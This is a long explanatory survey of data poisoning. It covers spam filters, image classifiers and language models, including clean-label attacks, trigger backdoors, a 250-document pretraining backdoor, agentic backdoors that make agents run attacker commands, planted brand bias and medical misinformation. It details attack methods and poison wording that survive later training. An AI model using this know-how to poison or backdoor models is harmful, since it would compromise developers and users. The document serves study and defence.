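Suppose a collector averages 1,000 temperature readings from a room. Of these, 990 are genuine and average 20 degrees. The other 10 come from faulty sensors, each wrong by 100 degrees, upwards or downwards at random. Most of these errors cancel, so the average typically moves by only about 0.3 degrees. An attacker who controls the same 10 readings sets them all to 120 degrees, and the average becomes

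(990 × 20 + 10 × 120) / 1,000 = 21

More data widens the gap between the effects of random errors and those of an attack. If 1,000 of 100,000 readings are bad, random errors typically move the average by about 0.03 degrees, but the attacker still moves it by a full degree.

The collector can limit the damage by lowering every value above 40 degrees to 40. The 10 fakes then raise the average only to 20.2, and the attacker needs 50 fakes among the 1,000 readings to reach 21. The median, the middle value of the sorted readings, moves even less. Ten high fakes shift it by five places among the genuine readings. If the genuine readings are spread evenly between 15 and 25 degrees, the median rises by about 0.05 degrees, whether the fakes are 40 or 120 degrees.

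Training a neural network also involves averaging. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the loss on that example. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how much random error this process tolerates. They took correctly labelled pictures of handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled copies of each one. A picture of a 3 had about 11 labels of "3" and about 10 of each other digit. A network trained on this data still classified more than 90% of clean test pictures correctly. The gradients from the random labels roughly cancelled out, which left the small pull of the one extra correct label. The network still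 needed about 2,000 correct labels when random labels outnumbered them ten to one, and 10,000 at fifty to one.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows, provided that errors are spread evenly over *K* classes and the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. For ten classes, this limit is 90%. Below it, the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one.

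Both results assume that nobody chooses the errors. Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong classes, and the networks still performed well as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. An attacker who wants to change one prediction can remove that margin by outweighing the examples that most affect it, without having to outnumber the correct labels in the whole dataset.

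### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Researchers describe the attacker's task as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. In the version that Cinà and colleagues give for availability attacks, slightly rewritten here, the attacker tries to

maximise *L*(*V*, *θ*(*P*)) over all *P* in *A*,

where *θ*(*P*) is the *θ* that minimises *T*(*D* ∪ *P*, *θ*)

The symbols have these meanings:

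- *D* is the clean training data, *P* is the poison, and *D* ∪ *P* is the two combined.
- *A* is the set of all poison the attacker could plant. It reflects limits such as how many examples they can add and whether they control the labels.
- *θ* (theta) stands for the model's parameters.
- *T* is the training loss, the measure of error that the developer's software minimises.
- *θ*(*P*) is the set of parameters that training produces when the poison is *P*.
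- *V* is the set of examples on which the attacker judges the result, and *L* is the loss they want to be high on those examples.

For an availability attack, *V* is a sample of ordinary inputs and *L* is the model's error on them. For a targeted attack, *V* contains the chosen target, and for a backdoor it contains inputs with the trigger. In the last two cases, the attacker usually adds a second term to keep accuracy high on other inputs.

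The temperature example fits this description. The "model" is a single number *θ*, and *T* is the sum of the squared differences between *θ* and the readings, so the *θ* that minimises *T* is the average. The attacker wants *θ* to be far from 20 and can add ten readings of up to 120 degrees. Because the average has a simple formula, the attacker can easily work out that all ten should be 120. If the collector minimises the sum of absolute differences instead, *θ* is the median, and the same ten readings barely change it.

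A neural network has no such formula. To find out what a given *P* does, the attacker has to train a network on it. To improve *P* in small steps, they need to know how changing one pixel would affect the finished parameters. To calculate this exactly, they must trace the pixel's effect back through every step of training. The developer's network will also start from different random parameters than the attacker's and train on the examples in a different order, and the attacker usually does not have all of *D*. Practical attacks therefore rely on approximations.

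### Flipped labels and optimised points

In the simplest attack, label flipping, the attacker changes labels and leaves the inputs alone. Random flips are inefficient because they partly cancel out, but the best flips are hard to find. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten labels out of 1,000, and Cinà and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. Attackers therefore use shortcuts, such as flipping labels only within the group of similar examples where they want errors.

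An attacker who can change the inputs as well as the labels can do more damage. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. They started with an example from one class and gave it the other class's label. They then calculated which small change to the example would most increase the classifier's error on a separate set of data, made that change, updated the classifier and repeated these steps until the error stopped rising. The calculation is practical because the boundary moves smoothly and predictably when one training point moves slightly.

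The researchers trained classifiers to tell pairs of digits apart, such as 7 and 1, each on 100 pictures. In the runs they show, adding one optimised picture, about 1% of the examples, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping one random label raised it much less. For 7 and 1, the optimised picture began as a 7 labelled "1", and the optimisation straightened its lower stroke so that it looked more like a 1.

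With so few pictures, the results varied widely between runs. The attacker knew the training data and chose the poison's label. Biggio and colleagues call this control of the label an important practical limitation, since users or experts often assign labels.

### Poisoning a spam filter

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker can do serious damage without choosing labels. They attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, by sending it emails that it correctly learned as spam.

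SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in the two kinds of mail:

score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

It adjusts the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines the scores of a message's most informative words into a number from 0 to 1. By default, it marks messages that score above 0.9 as spam and those between 0.15 and 0.9 as "unsure".

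In the dictionary attack, each attack email contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.09, before any adjustment. After the filter trains on 101 attack emails, the word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score is 0.68. The scores of thousands of other words rise in the same way, so legitimate messages begin to look like spam.

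The researchers tested this on a public collection of real email, with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack emails built from the 90,000 most common words in online discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Attack emails built from an English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings.

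The 101 attack emails were 1% of the messages but a far larger share of the words. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 such emails contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original data. At that ratio, 101 would have made up about three quarters of all tokens. A check on message length would probably have caught the attack emails.

The focused attack is harder to spot. As in the earlier example of spam that mentions a rival's name, the attacker fills the spam with words that one expected message is likely to use. The researchers added 300 attack emails to 5,000 ordinary ones, so the attack emails made up 5.7% of the total. (They report 16%, apparently by mistake.) When the attacker guessed only 30% of the target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the 20 messages tested.

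### Clean-label attacks on images

In a clean-label attack on an image classifier, the attacker slightly alters pictures but keeps their labels correct, so a person who checks a picture of a dog labelled "dog" finds nothing wrong.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used a method called feature collision. A network turns a picture into features, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and the last layer assigns a class based on them. To get one photograph of a fish classified as a dog, the attacker starts with a picture of a dog and looks for the altered picture *x* that minimises

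‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖²

where *f* gives a picture's features, *t* is the target fish, *b* is the original dog picture, and the bars measure distance. The first term brings the altered picture's features close to those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and *β* sets the balance between them. Training then moves the boundary so that the altered picture counts as a dog, and the nearby fish usually ends up on the same side.

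Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a network that distinguishes dogs from fish. They trained only its last layer, using 1,800 clean pictures and one poisoned one. The attack succeeded for all 1,099 targets, but the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures, so it was certain to fit the poison. When they trained every layer, the network's features changed so that the poisoned picture was again grouped with its own class, and the target's classification did not change. In this setting, they needed about 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

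*MetaPoison* (2020) was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. It approximates the two-level problem by looking ahead through a few steps of training instead of the whole run. This still takes a lot of computing. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues calculate in *Witches' Brew* (2020) that one attack uses as much as 8,893 passes through the training data.

Their own method, gradient matching, avoids most of that cost. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one photograph of an otter as a labrador. The direct way would be to add the otter to the training set with the label "labrador", but a human checker would notice. The attacker instead alters correctly labelled labrador pictures so that they push the parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled otter would. They minimise

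1 − cosine similarity of *g* and *h*

where *g* is the gradient that the otter would produce with the false label, and *h* is the sum of the gradients that the altered labradors produce with their true labels. If *g* and *h* point the same way, each training step that reduces the loss on the labradors also makes the network more likely to call the otter a labrador. The attacker calculates both on an ordinary trained network and does not need the rest of the training data.

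The table compares four methods by how often a newly trained network gave the target the attacker's label. The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with 1% of the training images poisoned. The attacker could change pixels twice as much in the smaller network's tests.

| Method | How it crafts the poison | 6-layer network | 18-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Imitates the gradient of the mislabelled target | 86.3% | 90.0% |
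| Bullseye polytope | Surrounds the target's features with poisoned examples | 78.8% | 3.8% |
| Poison Frogs | Brings each example's features close to the target's | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| MetaPoison | Looks ahead through a few training steps | 35.0% | 42.5% |

The two feature-based methods failed on the deeper network, whose features changed during training. Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs. The attack poisoned 0.05% of the images, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and succeeded 80% of the time against an 18-layer network. Poisoning the images took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

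These results depend on how well the attacker anticipates the developer's training. Developers often crop and flip pictures at random, and this alone cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose back to 91% when the attacker applied similar changes while crafting the poison. In another test with smaller pixel changes, poison made for one type of network worked 45% of the time against that type but only 8% against an older design. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded poisoned ImageNet data to a Google service that trains models for customers. In five runs on one target, the trained model ranked the attacker's label first only once, but placed it in the top five every time.

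Later work has mostly extended these methods to other kinds of training rather than replacing them. *SAGE* (2026), a study of how to clean poisoned data, still tests its defence against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. *DPOison-VL* (2026) applies the clean-label idea to models that answer questions about pictures. Developers train such models on pairs of answers, with a label showing which is better. The attacker makes imperceptible changes to the pictures but leaves every answer and label correct. However, the attack assumes access to the model's parameters before this training begins.

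### How a network learns a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier to read a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a speed-limit sign, a backdoor much like the earlier yellow-sticker example. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%.

A network can learn this from few examples because almost no clean examples contradict them. Correctly labelled stop signs outweigh a random labelling error, but hardly any of them have a sticky note. The quickest way to reduce the loss on the poisoned pictures is to associate the note with the false label, which doesn't increase the loss on the clean ones. Large networks learn the association more easily because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, they have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples with little effect on ordinary ones.

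The backdoor also survived further training. Gu and colleagues retrained an American sign classifier on Swedish signs, and the new model's accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. In their scenario, the attacker ran the original training and could have changed more than the data. The attacker in *CBV* (2026) has much less control. They aim to plant a backdoor by publishing a poisoned dataset of correctly labelled pictures, without knowing what model anyone will train on it.

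### Ruining a whole model and making data unlearnable

Degrading a large neural network's overall performance is harder, because the poisoned examples have to counteract clean examples of every kind. Cinà and colleagues considered it an open question whether such an availability attack could seriously damage a deep network under practical conditions.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reduced neural networks to the accuracy of random guessing by poisoning as little as 1% of the data points. They began with a gradient that would undo the network's learning and searched for pictures that would produce a gradient close to it. But their attacker sees the current parameters and submits new poisoned pictures at every training step, which someone who plants pictures on a website for a crawler to collect cannot do.

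An attacker who controls most or all of the data has an easier task, and may be the data's rightful owner. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) proposes that people add invisible noise to their photographs before posting them, so that others cannot usefully train on them. The noise lowers the training loss because a network can fit the labels using the noise alone, which leaves little gradient for learning about the faces.

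Fowl (2022), in *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, suggests that social media companies could protect their users' pictures in a similar way. Fowl altered pictures so that an existing network would misclassify them, and released them with their original labels. Networks trained on these pictures often did worse than random guessing on normal pictures because they had learned false associations. For example, if pictures of dogs contain patterns that networks associate with cats, a new network may learn to call those patterns "dog" and then misclassify real cats.

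*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that a developer can defeat the original protective noise with adversarial training, in which the network trains on pictures altered to increase its loss. The paper introduces stronger noise designed to resist this. But people cannot add noise to copies of their photographs that others have already downloaded.

### What accuracy tests miss

An availability attack causes errors on ordinary inputs, so a filter that misclassifies 36% of legitimate mail will fail any reasonable test, and its users will probably complain before anyone tests it.

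A targeted attack may change only one answer, which alters the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points in a test of 10,000 pictures. In the dog and fish experiment, poisoning lowered accuracy from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two of the 1,099 test pictures. Retraining a model on clean data can easily change accuracy by that much. A backdoor doesn't affect the test results unless somebody includes the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

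Nelson and colleagues found the same limit when they tried to defend their spam filter. They trained small filters with and without each suspect email and compared the results on 50 other messages. Each dictionary email caused at least 6.8 additional errors on legitimate mail on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4. A simple threshold therefore caught all the dictionary emails with no false alarms. It could not distinguish the focused attack from ordinary spam, because that attack harmed the filtering of a message that had not yet arrived.

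Poison can also change behaviour that accuracy does not measure. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model reveal secrets from other people's training data. In tests on models that process pictures and text, the researchers chose 100 of 200,000 training examples and crafted 100 poisoned examples for each one. These 10,000 poisoned examples equalled about 5% of the training examples. The researchers' success rate in extracting the secrets rose from 1–7% to 98%, while validation accuracy did not change.

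Even an availability attack can go undetected in testing if the test data comes from the same source as the poison. Suppose a developer downloads a collection of "unlearnable" photographs, sets some aside for testing and trains a network on the rest. If the added noise has the same pattern throughout each class, the network may score well on the test photographs by recognising the noise, then fail on ordinary photographs.

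## How much poisoned data is enough

A few hundred poisoned pages could easily affect a model trained on ten thousand pages, but intuitively they should have no effect on a model trained on billions. This dilution argument assumes that harm depends on the poisoned share of the training set, and that an attacker can plant only a limited amount of data. Under these assumptions, larger models are safer because they train on larger sets, which reduces the attacker's share.

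If an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger training sets are harder to poison because they require more poisoned tokens. A common rule of thumb is to train a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which comes to 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would then take 12 million for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger. For a set of 10 trillion tokens, roughly the minimum that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5, it would take 10 billion.

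The limit on what an attacker can plant is less firm than the argument suggests. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that a larger training set also gives attackers more places to plant poisoned data. But there is also a risk of exaggerating how much they can plant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, estimate that an attacker could control up to 0.27% of Dolma, an open training set, through Wikipedia alone. They multiply Wikipedia's 4.3% share of Dolma by Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which assumes a false edit to every article.

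The claim that harm depends on the share is more important, and it has some support in theory.

### A limit on overall accuracy

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied programs that learn from examples to sort items into two classes. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − *β*. Otherwise an attacker chooses it, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learning program. Kearns and Li proved that, except in trivial cases, no program can guarantee an error rate below *e* on both classes unless

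*β* < *e* / (1 + *e*)

To get below 1% error, the contaminated share must be under 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%. To get below 10%, it must be under 9.1%.

Suppose a spam filter is trained on 10,000 genuine spam emails, 100 of which mention a prize, and 10,000 genuine legitimate emails, 100 of which mention an invoice. An attacker adds 100 emails about invoices labelled as spam and 100 about prizes labelled as legitimate. Prizes and invoices now appear equally often under each label, so the same data could have arisen if invoices were the sign of spam and prizes were harmless. However the filter classifies these emails, in at least one of the two cases it misclassifies 1% of the genuine spam or 1% of the genuine legitimate emails. The attacker supplied 100 of every 10,100 emails, or 0.99%.

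Collecting more data does not help if the attacker's share stays the same. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* adds that a program needs many more examples as contamination approaches the limit. Near the limit, halving the gap between the two roughly quadruples the minimum number of examples.

The limit is also fairly close to what a program can achieve. Kearns and Li show that a program choosing from finitely many rules, with enough data and computing time, can tolerate any contamination below *e*/4 by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

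The share of poisoned data therefore matters for an availability attack. But the bound concerns the average error over ordinary inputs, and Kearns and Li remark that a program can in effect ignore inputs that hardly ever occur, because they add so little to that average. A backdoor affects only such inputs, so the bound sets no useful minimum on the amount of poisoned data needed to plant one.

### Experiments at fixed percentages

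Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text, would still affect the finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens controlled by the attacker. They then trained each model on clean examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, as developers do to make a chatbot helpful and safe.

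They planted four behaviours in separate models. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish, and after the later training it still worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Another made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could reveal confidential instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this backdoor revealed more than a handwritten request did. A third attack used no trigger and made the model favour one brand over another or repeat a factual error, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, and this bias also survived the later training.

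The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. The trigger still changed the model's answers, but often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted a backdoor after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, and found that safety training failed to remove it.

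The gibberish attack also worked when only 0.001% of the training tokens, or 1 million, were poisoned. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage always meant the same number of poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by keeping the number fixed while the training set grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much data. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained three models with each number, 72 models in total.

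The backdoor was again designed to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is how unpredictable text is. They compared the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made no visible difference to the attack.

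Other experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, training the finished model further on a small dataset. Whether that dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, it took 50 to 90 poisoned ones to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time, which was less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

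They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about a sixth more poison for the same 80% success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

This is likely because almost no clean examples contradict the backdoor, as with the sticky note on the stop sign. The researchers found that models needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training step, so the number of separate steps that include poison may matter too. They also suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because success hardly changed in the runs with half and twice the data, where only the amount of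 clean data differed. But those runs cover only a fourfold range.

### Limits of the 250-document result

Gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour to teach, because the model only has to produce nonsense when the trigger appears. A user would also notice it at once. Souly and colleagues leave open whether teaching a more complicated behaviour, such as taking a harmful action in a particular situation, requires more poisoned documents.

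The researchers also measured the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining, before any chatbot training. Further training can weaken a backdoor. When they continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the language-switch backdoor slowly became less reliable. How quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, in a way they could not explain.

Souly and colleagues then imitated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. This cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. This was a demanding test for the backdoor because the new examples directly corrected the behaviour the attacker wanted. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic later training.

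The training sets that Souly and colleagues tested ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, an increase of about 40-fold. Claude Opus 5's training set is nearly 40 times larger than the largest of these. The number of poisoned documents needed might stay constant up to that size as well, but no published experiment has tested this. An attacker would also have to plant many more than 250 documents, because 250 is the number that must reach the training set.

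### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and put their models through every stage of training. They tried to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, run a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. They poisoned only the pretraining data. They then trained the models on clean examples of good answers, clean pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practice tasks that rewarded correct commands.

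The researchers tried two types of trigger. A rare trigger is a string that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. An ordinary trigger is harmless-looking text that could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the results after all training, averaged over three runs, with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, any success in 32 attempts | Range over the three runs | Ordinary trigger, each attempt | Rare trigger, any success in 32 attempts |
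|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

The researchers gave the agent each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once, which produced the headline rates of 13.1% to 92.7%. This measure is generous, since a backdoor with a 1 in 50 chance of working on each attempt would score about 48%. It suits an attacker who needs to get into only one of many computers, but the success rate per attempt better describes the risk to a user who makes a single request. Even the rate per attempt reached 50.9% in the largest model.

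Later training did almost nothing to remove this backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after the first stage of later training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% at the end. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, so here the larger models really were easier to poison. This weakens the dilution argument more than the result of Souly and colleagues, who found only that larger models were no harder to poison. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The wide ranges for the two smaller sizes also show how much chance affects the result.

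The wording of the poison made a large difference. The results above came from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact in ordinary prose. Imitation conversations in which an assistant ran the command reached only 3.2% in the largest model with the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not change a belief.

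### How little poison was enough for an agent?

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the largest model, using the rare trigger and a single run at each poisoning rate. The success rate over 32 attempts fell from 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest poisoning rate still means 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues used a similar number of tokens, 420,000, in 250 documents that were about eight times as long. Their backdoor reliably produced gibberish before any later training, while the one in Hu and colleagues' study rarely worked after later training.

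In further runs with 250 of these shorter documents, the backdoor never worked at any of the three model sizes. Those documents held only about 50,000 tokens in total, so the failure does not contradict Souly and colleagues. It also does not show that complicated backdoors need a constant number of documents. Each model was trained on a dataset suited to its size. With the rare trigger and 50,000 documents, the success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Single runs vary too much to show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data mattered.

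The gap in the evidence is wider for the ordinary trigger, the more worrying one. The attack on the largest model failed with 250 documents and reached 92.7% with roughly 500,000. Hu and colleagues tested no amounts in between, so the amount needed could be anywhere in that range.

### A planted brand preference

A company that poisons training data to make chatbots recommend its cars would leave out the trigger, so that the attack influences every customer who asks. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of attack alongside their study of blog comments. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and mixed in short texts that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They then trained the models on clean examples of instructions and answers (instruction tuning).

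To measure the preference, they gave each model 20 new questions and two answers to each, identical except that the brand names were swapped. The score is how often the model assigned a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's brand. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this score, compared with a clean model of the same size, averaged over three pairs of brands. The percentages in the headings are shares of the pretraining tokens.

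| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.01% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the effect seems to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share of the training data. At a fixed poisoning rate, larger models train on more poison because their training sets are larger. At 0.01%, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its score rose by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 280,000, and its score rose by 11.1 points, although its dataset was 11 times as large. With ten times as much poison in each dataset, the increases were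 18.6 and 17.6 points, respectively.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the increase fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, which is hard to tell from chance with 20 questions for each pair of brands. When the poison looked like plain text, without markers such as "Q" and "A", the increase disappeared in models of this size.

Zhang and colleagues had found that a similar bias survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of poison probably does not explain why their result differs from that of Graf and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues divided about 100 million tokens among 100 comparisons, while Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens about a single pair of brands. The different examples the two groups used for later training may matter more.

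### Why backdoors and preferences may respond differently to scale

Later training may be the main difference. Developers train a chatbot on thousands of ordinary questions, and some of what it learns about giving balanced answers probably carries over to questions about cars. These clean examples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't teach the model to respond to it differently. This would also explain why safety training removed the backdoor for harmful requests in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, since safety training teaches a model to refuse those requests. In contrast, the later training of Hu and colleagues' agents did not address the trigger.

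Contradiction cannot be the whole explanation, though. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor for harmful requests in the open model Llama 3.1, then fine-tuned it on harmless examples unrelated to those requests. After 100,000 of these examples, the backdoor had almost stopped working.

Genuine text may also dilute a planted preference. A larger crawl contains more honest reviews of Renaults but no more uses of a secret trigger. The effect of a planted preference would then depend on the attacker's share of the text on that subject. The results before instruction tuning do not show such dilution, perhaps because even 260,000 tokens of praise for one brand over another outweighed all the genuine comparisons in those fairly small datasets.

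Some of the apparent fading may come from the test format. Graf and colleagues questioned the untuned models in the same format as the poison, but the tuned models in a chat format the poison never used. A larger model may be better at learning that a preference belongs to one kind of text. If so, tuning did not erase the preference, and a different wording might bring it back. The headline measures also differ, because one averages over questions and the other counts success in any of 32 attempts, which makes a weak backdoor look strong.

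### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with false claims about medicine, a subject that already has plenty of accurate text. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the false claims made up 1 million of 100 billion tokens, in 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate.

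Harm did not rise in proportion to the amount of poisoned data. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, vaccine misinformation made more than 7% of answers harmful at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, and more than 10% of answers contained false information at 0.01%.

The researchers estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They followed the dilution argument, multiplying the number of articles by 20 because the dataset is 20 times as large. If the attack instead depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, as the gibberish attack did, 2,000 articles would still be enough.

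The true figure could well lie between the two, because a larger dataset also contains more accurate articles about vaccines. The 60 medical topics in the study averaged more than 200,000 mentions each. An attacker who chose an obscure subject would have less to compete with, and the study's supplement lists the names of particular medicines among the rarest medical terms in the Pile, the text collection that the researchers poisoned. The difference between $5 and $100 would not deter an attacker, but it is much harder to get 40,000 articles into a training set than 2,000.

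## Known poisoning campaigns and the evidence that they worked

In the experiments on false medical claims and gibberish triggers, researchers put the poison into the training set themselves and then measured what it did. Outside the laboratory, an attacker has to get it there, and the public seldom learns whether they succeeded. Claims about real campaigns rest on three levels of evidence:

- **Attempt:** somebody deliberately published or submitted data so that a model would learn from it.
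- **Inclusion:** the data was in a set on which somebody trained a model.
- **Effect:** the model behaved differently because of that data.

An organiser's announcement can show that someone attempted to poison a model. Showing that the data entered a training set requires inspecting the set or getting a statement from its owner. Showing that the data affected the model is hardest, because it requires comparing the model with one trained without the data or tracing a particular error back to the data. A chatbot's false answer proves none of these, since the chatbot may have looked the falsehood up or made it up.

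### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's spam filter learns from users' reports of messages as spam or "not spam". Bursztein, who led research on online abuse at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift the filter in their favour. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

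Bursztein's account is good evidence that attackers tried to poison Gmail's spam filter, because it comes from the company that received the false reports. He does not say whether those reports reached the training data or whether more spam got through afterwards. The attempts may have achieved little, since Gmail combined several classifiers with a separate system that tracks senders' reputations.

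In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. Bursztein also counts this campaign as poisoning, but such ratings lower an app's average score directly, whether or not any model learns from them.

### Crafted files in malware scanners

Antivirus companies receive far more suspicious files than their staff can examine, so they automate much of the work. Many of the files come from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file to have dozens of antivirus programs scan it.

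On 6 March 2013, somebody fed Microsoft's systems hundreds of harmless files that contained fragments of the patterns antivirus programs use to recognise malware. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that Microsoft corrected the mistake within eight hours, but that it affected hundreds of thousands of customers.

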